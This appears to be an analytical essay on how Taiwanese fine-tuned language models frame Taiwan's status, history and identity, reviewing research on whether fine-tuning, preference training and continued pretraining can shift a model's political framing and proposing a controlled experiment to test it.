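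The digital ministry's evaluation centre, the AIEC, bases its "Taiwan values" score on social consensus. 邱 reported that the questions concern matters on which Taiwanese society has "a certain consensus" (具一定共識), but did not say how much agreement is enough. Such an answer key is hard for any party to attack, but it leaves out the disputes that make Taiwan's status a difficult subject for a model. On identity, for example, 63 percent is a clear majority but hardly a consensus.

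A third standard is balance, which would require an answer to say who holds which view. It suits questions about the future, such as whether Taiwan should seek formal independence. But it can mislead on questions of fact, for example by giving "Beijing governs Taiwan" and "Taipei governs Taiwan" equal weight. A tester would also have to decide whose views to include. An answer that gives only Beijing's view and the DPP's leaves out the KMT, which represents a large part of Taiwan's electorate.

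| Question | Constitution, law and government practice | Social consensus | Balance between views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs Taiwan? | The ROC government | The same | The same, adding that the PRC claims the island |
| What is the country called? | The Republic of China | Only the official name is common ground | Both names, with who prefers which and why |
| Are people in Taiwan Chinese? | No clear answer | No consensus | The share who choose each identity |
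| What happened on 28 February 1947? | No answer | The killings, but not every question of blame | The killings, with the competing accounts of them |
| Should Taiwan unify with the mainland? | The text anticipates unification but doesn't require it | No agreed answer | The arguments for and against |

None of the three works for every question. The most sensible combination is to score questions about who governs Taiwan as facts, compare answers about identity with survey results, and check that answers about disputed history and the future attribute each view to the people who hold it. Ko also recommends reporting opinions separately from facts, although the 16 pairs in the October test still mix the two.

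### What a test of identity and history would ask

Existing tests cover very little of this. Ko's October set has 22 pairs, including the controls. Two concern what became of the ROC in 1949, and three concern the 1989 protests in Beijing. None covers Japanese rule, the killings of 1947 or national identity. One of the 1949 pairs contrasts "The Republic of China is a sovereign, independent state" with the claim that it ceased to exist in 1949. NVIDIA's model scored +0.68 on this pair in Traditional Chinese and +0.28 in English, so a model's score on the ROC's status can vary more between languages than its overall index suggests.

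The test of Taiwanese models closest to this topic is *TWBias* (Hsieh, Huang and Tsai, 2024), which measures stereotypes. It uses sentences collected from the Taiwanese forum PTT and from YouTube about women, men and four ethnic groups in Taiwan: Indigenous peoples, Hakka, Hoklo and Waishengren (people who came from the mainland around 1949 and their descendants). The test swaps one group's name for another and compares the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences. This can reveal a prejudice against Waishengren, but not whether the model treats them as Taiwanese, Chinese or both.

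Hsieh and colleagues also gave the Taiwanese models Taiwan-LLM, TAIDE and Breeze sentences about women, with and without the markers that normally surround a chat message. The apparent bias was far more statistically significant without the markers. A political test of these models would therefore need to use the proper chat format.

No published test seems to have compared a Taiwanese Llama model with Meta's own Llama on questions about national identity or the history of the 1940s. The Academia Sinica chatbot said it was Chinese when users tried it out, not in a planned comparison. A proper test could start with these questions.

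| Question | What to look for in the answer |
|---|---|
| What was life in Taiwan like between 1895 and 1945? | Whether it calls the period 日治 ("Japanese rule") or 日據 ("Japanese occupation"), and whether it treats 1945 as a return to the motherland |
| What happened on 28 February 1947? | Who did the killing, and whose history the event belongs to |
| What happened to the Republic of China in 1949? | Whether it moved, ceased to exist or became one of two governments in a divided China |
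| Are you Chinese? | Whether the model claims a nationality, and which one |
| Are people in Taiwan Chinese? | Whether it separates nationality from ancestry and culture, and whether it mentions how people describe themselves |

The last two questions need particular care in translation. The English word "Chinese" covers both 中國人, which usually implies belonging to China as a nation, and 華人, which refers to ancestry or culture. Many people in Taiwan who reject the first word accept the second, so a test should include both.

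The killings of 1947 show why someone has to read the answers. Here are three invented replies to the question about 28 February.

- In the PRC's terms: "The people of Taiwan rose up against the Kuomintang's reactionary rule. Their patriotic struggle was part of the Chinese people's fight for liberation."
- In Taiwanese terms: "Anger at the new Chinese administration turned into an uprising across Taiwan. Government troops from the mainland killed thousands of civilians, and for decades people were afraid to talk about it."
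- With each view attributed: "ROC troops killed thousands of people in Taiwan after an uprising that began on 28 February 1947. The Chinese Communist Party presents the uprising as part of its own revolution. Many people in Taiwan remember it as a massacre by a government from outside, and the parties still disagree about how much responsibility the ROC's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, bears."

All three reflect badly on the government, so asking a model whether the government was in the wrong probably wouldn't distinguish them. None contains a phrase from Ko's list. The constitution doesn't help either, because it is the constitution of the state the troops belonged to. The three differ on whether the uprising was part of China's revolution or of Taiwan's own history, and a tester can find that out only by asking an open question and reading the answer.

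Such a test would put each question in several natural wordings, in both scripts and with both names for the state. Scorers shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. They could record which names an answer uses, whom it holds responsible and which claims it attributes to a source, without first deciding which party in Taiwan is right.

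## Whether supervised fine-tuning alone is the limit

Suppose a careful test found that TAIDE and Llama describe Taiwan's history in much the same terms. It would be tempting to conclude that supervised fine-tuning is too weak to change a model's politics, but that would run together three different claims:

- Supervised fine-tuning can't change political framing.
- It can change framing, but only on the subjects that its examples cover.
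- It could have changed how Llama frames Taiwan, but the Taiwanese teams used it for other purposes.

Each claim would call for a different remedy. If fine-tuning can't change framing, a team needs more pretraining. If it changes framing only on the subjects its examples cover, the team needs examples on many more subjects. If nobody has fine-tuned the models specifically to change framing, doing that may be enough.

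Experiments from 2025 and 2026 strongly suggest that supervised fine-tuning alone is not the limit, although nearly all of them measured stances or values, not framing. The evidence on coverage is mixed. The Taiwanese teams' publications mostly support the claim about their aims.

### How an example changes other answers

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make each token of an example answer more likely and the alternatives less likely. The gradient on each example token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token, so the model learns almost nothing from an answer it would have written anyway.

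The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so fine-tuning also affects its answers to questions outside the training set. The effect is largest for questions that the model processes in much the same way as the training examples. Its answers to questions unlike any of the examples still depend mostly on pretraining.

In a hypothetical case, a team fine-tunes a model on 400 letters, 300 translations, 290 summaries and ten questions about Taiwan's government. A user then asks what happened to Taiwan in 1945, which none of the 1,000 examples covers. For simplicity, the model can answer only that Taiwan "returned to the motherland" or that it "came under the Republic of China". Before fine-tuning, the probability of the motherland answer is 60 percent.

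The log-odds of that answer, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the alternative's, are ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. Say that training on this very question would lower them by 3. Training on other questions lowers them by 3s, where s is the share of the effect that carries over:

new log-odds = 0.41 − 3s

| Training examples | s | Probability of "returned to the motherland" |
|---|---|---|
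| Letters, translations and summaries only | 0 | 60% |
| The same plus ten on Taiwan's government, which the model learns as separate facts | 0.1 | 53% |
| The same plus ten on Taiwan's government, from which it learns to answer as someone in Taiwan would | 0.5 | 25% |
| The same plus an example about 1945 | 1 | 7% |

The two middle rows have identical training data but very different results. Training data alone isn't enough to predict how far a model will generalize, so the claim about coverage needs experiments. The top row suggests that training TAIDE to write letters and summaries left most of its answers about Taiwan as they were after earlier training.

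Real general-purpose data has more influence than the top row implies. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular instruction datasets and followed their answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. The datasets were WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, largely GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic exercises. WildChat raised a small Llama 3 model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only one point but raised support for immigration by 15.

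Both shifts match the training data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. The result shows that a few political examples in a general dataset can affect a model's politics, even if its developers only wanted to teach it to follow instructions. It doesn't show that letters and summaries alone can do this, since both datasets contained related examples.

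This suggests that fine-tuning may have made Taiwan-LLM more neutral about Taiwan rather than more Taiwanese, since it learned to converse mostly from GPT-3.5's answers. TAIDE's training conversations were synthetic, like Alpaca's, which is consistent with the suspicion that the model agrees too readily.

### Experiments that changed a model's values

The Taiwanese blogger iamhlb argues that Taiwan can get a model with its own values without training one from scratch, and cites a study of Singapore as evidence. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. It tested whether a model told to answer as a typical member of a group, such as Chinese Buddhists in Singapore, picked that group's most common answer.

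Fine-tuning seven open models on 10,700 examples from 50 groups raised their average accuracy from 45.0 to 62.4 percent on 48 other groups, which were defined by new combinations of age, ethnicity and religion. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 51.4 to 68.5 percent, while GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, scored 57.4 percent without the training.

The models generalized less than these figures suggest, because the test reused the 214 training questions and only the groups were new. On 49 of the questions, every group had the same most common answer, so a model could do well by learning one answer for all of Singapore. The improvement nearly vanished when the models had to answer in their own words. A judge model compared their answers with GPT-4.1's, and their win rate for expressing the right values rose by 2.2 points.

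The benefits were also uneven across groups. The accuracy gap between the best and worst served groups narrowed from 24 to 18 percent of the best group's score, but the gap in how far off the wrong answers were widened from 28 to about 34 percent. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training on the most common answer also hides disagreement within a group. A Taiwanese team that trained its model this way on identity would teach it that people in Taiwan call themselves Taiwanese, and would leave out the third who don't reject the label "Chinese".

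*CultureLLM* (2024), which iamhlb also cites, had earlier used the same survey. Its developers automatically reworded the questions, kept the original answers and fine-tuned a separate model for each culture. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) rechecked this approach and found that training on survey answers alone didn't separate the cultures clearly and left the models with less factual knowledge. Adding descriptions of what people consider acceptable in particular situations separated the cultures more clearly. If the same holds for politics, a Taiwanese team would do better to write conversations about specific events than to collect answers to an opinion poll.

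Large gains in accuracy can also come mostly from a model learning to answer in the required form. In *LKValues* (2026), a study of Sri Lankan values, fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy in Sinhala from 49.1 percent to 80.1 or 84.1 percent, depending on the method. But before training, 34.5 percent of its Sinhala outputs weren't valid answers. If the test counted those as wrong, about 75 percent of the model's valid answers were already right, and most of the gain came from producing fewer invalid ones.

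*CultureConverse* (2026) offers better evidence of transfer. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 27,860 dialogues about helping people from different cultures in East and Southeast Asia with everyday matters. The model also improved on seven multiple-choice tests of culture, a format absent from its training data. The gains are preliminary and concern cultural knowledge and advice more than politics.

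Experiments on politics needed much less data. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that two to three dozen example answers can shift a model's political alignment. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) present the strongest challenge to the claim about coverage in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, with answers in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. One version of the answers leaned right and another left.

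The models' answers then changed even on subjects the examples never mentioned, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning examples moved these answers an average of 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning ones moved them 0.17 to the left. Fifty examples of workplace advice moved them almost as far left. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model partly infers what kind of person would write such answers, then answers as that person. In the invented example above, this corresponds to the row where s is 0.5.

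A Taiwanese team should expect a weaker effect. When Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the size and family that TAIDE now uses, the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of general data also weakened the effect on GPT-4.1. The left-leaning version kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning one still differed significantly on only two of ten subjects. A few political examples among thousands of office tasks may therefore have very little effect on answers about other subjects.

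Two studies suggest a larger role for pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested for cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) after training different base models on each other's instruction data. The biases depended mostly on the base model. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. Neither result rules out that fine-tuning can change a model's framing. A habit of reasoning is probably harder to retrain than a choice between two accounts of 1945 that the model has already learned, and general instruction data probably contain little about court cases.

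### What the Taiwanese teams trained for

These experiments don't help a team that never tries to change the framing. The clearest example is *Efficient Training of Robust Traditional Chinese LLaMA-1B*, which used continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, all aimed at language. Its 1,500 fine-tuning examples covered translation in both directions, two kinds of question about a given text, and outlines. In DPO, the preferred answer was the one written purely in Traditional Chinese.

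The developers then measured how often the model's output contained anything else. The share of answers that contained nothing else rose from about 10 to 30 percent. They didn't test what the model wrote about Taiwan, and the training method gives no reason to expect a change there. They also describe FoxBrain, a version of Llama 3.1 from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, as a model for supply chain decisions, document processing and reasoning.

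TAIDE is a partial exception because an unknown number of its conversations dealt with "Taiwanese values", a subject close to framing. If these were a small share of the total, Graham and colleagues' mixing experiment suggests that they had little effect on other subjects. Llama-3-Taiwan's team has made too little public for us to judge what it wanted the instruction data to do.

### What other kinds of training add

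The strongest evidence is for continued pretraining, and it comes from an experiment on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, one of the two models that Taiwan-LLM started from. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining on Chinese news articles that the PRC government had scripted, then gave it standard conversational training in English. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese prompts about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. No change would have given 50 percent.

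The English training came last and didn't undo the effect. This supports the idea that training on general instruction data leaves many political answers from earlier training unchanged. It also suggests that Taiwan-LLM's 20 million local documents, about 3,000 times as many, could well have changed how the model describes Taiwan.

But the comparison makes Taiwan-LLM look better than it should. Scripted news repeats the same phrases, which Waight and colleagues think makes it easier for a model to learn. People on Taiwanese social media, by contrast, contradict one another. The prompts were also about China's government, not Taiwan's status. Training on a random sample of other Chinese web text made the model more favourable to Beijing too, though by less. Some of the effect may therefore come from training on more Chinese text of any kind.

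The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to Traditional Chinese. Mainland articles in Simplified characters could therefore shape the answers a user in Taipei gets, even if the developers never converted those articles to Traditional characters.

Preference training can change a model's stance, but only if the paired answers differ in stance. When Bhatia and colleagues used two standard preference datasets, the models' stances barely moved, because the better and worse answers mostly differed in style. For 9,453 prompts, they then paired an answer supporting a position with one opposing it. Training on these pairs with DPO greatly strengthened a stance the model already leaned toward and partly shifted one it leaned against. PPO, an older method that penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, changed almost nothing.

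Llama-3-Taiwan's DPO pairs are undescribed. If they were standard, they probably had little effect on its political answers. To change the framing, a team would have to pair an answer in Beijing's terms with a better answer to the same question.

Such pairs might not have to be in Chinese. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) trained models with DPO on English party manifestos, and the models' opinions shifted almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They didn't test Chinese, and opinions may transfer less from English to Chinese. Waight and colleagues' model changed most in Chinese and in languages that share Chinese characters.

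A system prompt takes far fewer resources than any training. In Ko's October 2026 test, a four-sentence system prompt moved a modified build of Qwen to between +0.93 and +0.97 on the yes-or-no index, which is almost entirely on the ROC side.

That is a larger change than any training experiment here produced, but it came on the kind of question a prompt can most easily settle. The unmodified Qwen's open answers also showed that a model can score neutral on this index and still use Beijing's framing. Graham and colleagues found that describing a persona in the system prompt strongly changed a model's tone but changed its underlying ideology less coherently. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), adding explicit prompts to models already fine-tuned on political ideologies brought only marginal gains. Anyone who downloads a model can also leave out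 the prompt, which removes its effect.

### The experiment that would decide the matter

iamhlb has called for testers to compare an original base model with its Taiwanese version and with versions trained on other models' answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* crossed base models with instruction datasets, and a similar design would separate the three views of what decides a model's framing.

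The experiment would start with a Llama base model that Meta has not trained for conversation, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers would keep one copy as it is and continue pretraining another on Taiwanese text. They would then fine-tune each copy separately on three sets of instruction data, producing six models. All three sets would use the same prompts. People in Taiwan would write the answers for the first set. The second would use English answers translated into Traditional Chinese, and the third would use mainland answers converted to Traditional characters. Finally, the researchers would copy the six models and train the copies on preference pairs that favour Taiwanese terms over Beijing's, for a total of twelve models.

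In the table, "American" means the framing Llama probably already has, in which Taiwan governs itself but is mainly a problem between Washington and Beijing. Where an entry has two parts, the second is the prediction after preference training. Preference training should not change the other entries.

| Continued pretraining on Taiwanese text | Instruction data | If local training decides | If the base model's pretraining decides | If the origin of the instruction data decides |
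|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Taiwanese | Partly Taiwanese, then Taiwanese | American | Taiwanese |
| No | Translated English | American, then partly Taiwanese | American | American |
| No | Converted mainland | Partly PRC, then mixed | American | PRC |
| Yes | Taiwanese | Taiwanese | American | Taiwanese |
| Yes | Translated English | Taiwanese | American | American |
| Yes | Converted mainland | Mixed, then Taiwanese | American | PRC |

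These are the strict versions of the views. Someone who thinks instruction data determine a model's answers might well think the same of preference pairs, and would then expect every model to move toward Taiwanese terms at the end of training.

The model pretrained on Taiwanese text and fine-tuned on mainland answers is the most informative, because each view predicts a different result for it. The model pretrained on Taiwanese text and fine-tuned on answers translated from English is the closest to Taiwan-LLM. If it uses Taiwanese terms, Taiwan-LLM's builders were right that local text can give a model a Taiwanese outlook even when its conversational training data came from an American model.

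Existing evidence makes some of these predictions doubtful. Waight and colleagues' result suggests that continued pretraining would have an effect even with English instruction data, and DeepSeek's distilled Llama models suggest that fine-tuning on mainland answers would have an effect even without continued pretraining. The strict view that the base model's pretraining determines a model's answers would therefore probably fail. A weaker version could survive if the models kept Llama's framing on subjects that the instruction data left out.

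To test that, the researchers could include examples about Taiwan's government and elections in the three instruction sets, but none about history or identity, then ask the models about 1945, 1947 and whether people in Taiwan are Chinese. If the three sets led to different answers to these questions, fine-tuning would have changed more than its examples covered. If the answers differed only on government and elections, the claim about coverage would be right, at least for a Llama of this size.

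A few precautions would matter:

- **More Chinese text.** Another copy of Llama should get continued pretraining on an equal amount of general Chinese text. Otherwise the researchers couldn't tell the effect of Taiwanese text from the effect of more Chinese.
- **The starting point.** *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that base models often write incoherent answers or ignore instructions, which makes their politics hard to measure. The untouched base is therefore a poor baseline. A copy fine-tuned on a small set of conversations with no political content would be better.
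- **Scripts and answers.** The questions should be in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English, and the models should answer in their own words, because a forced choice would often miss the difference between American and Taiwanese framing.

A national project would have enough computing power for this experiment. The six main models can share one round of continued pretraining, and the general Chinese control needs a second. Two rounds the size of TAIDE's training run for its first Llama 3 model would take about eight days on 24 chips. Fine-tuning and preference training use far less text, so they would add comparatively little computing time.
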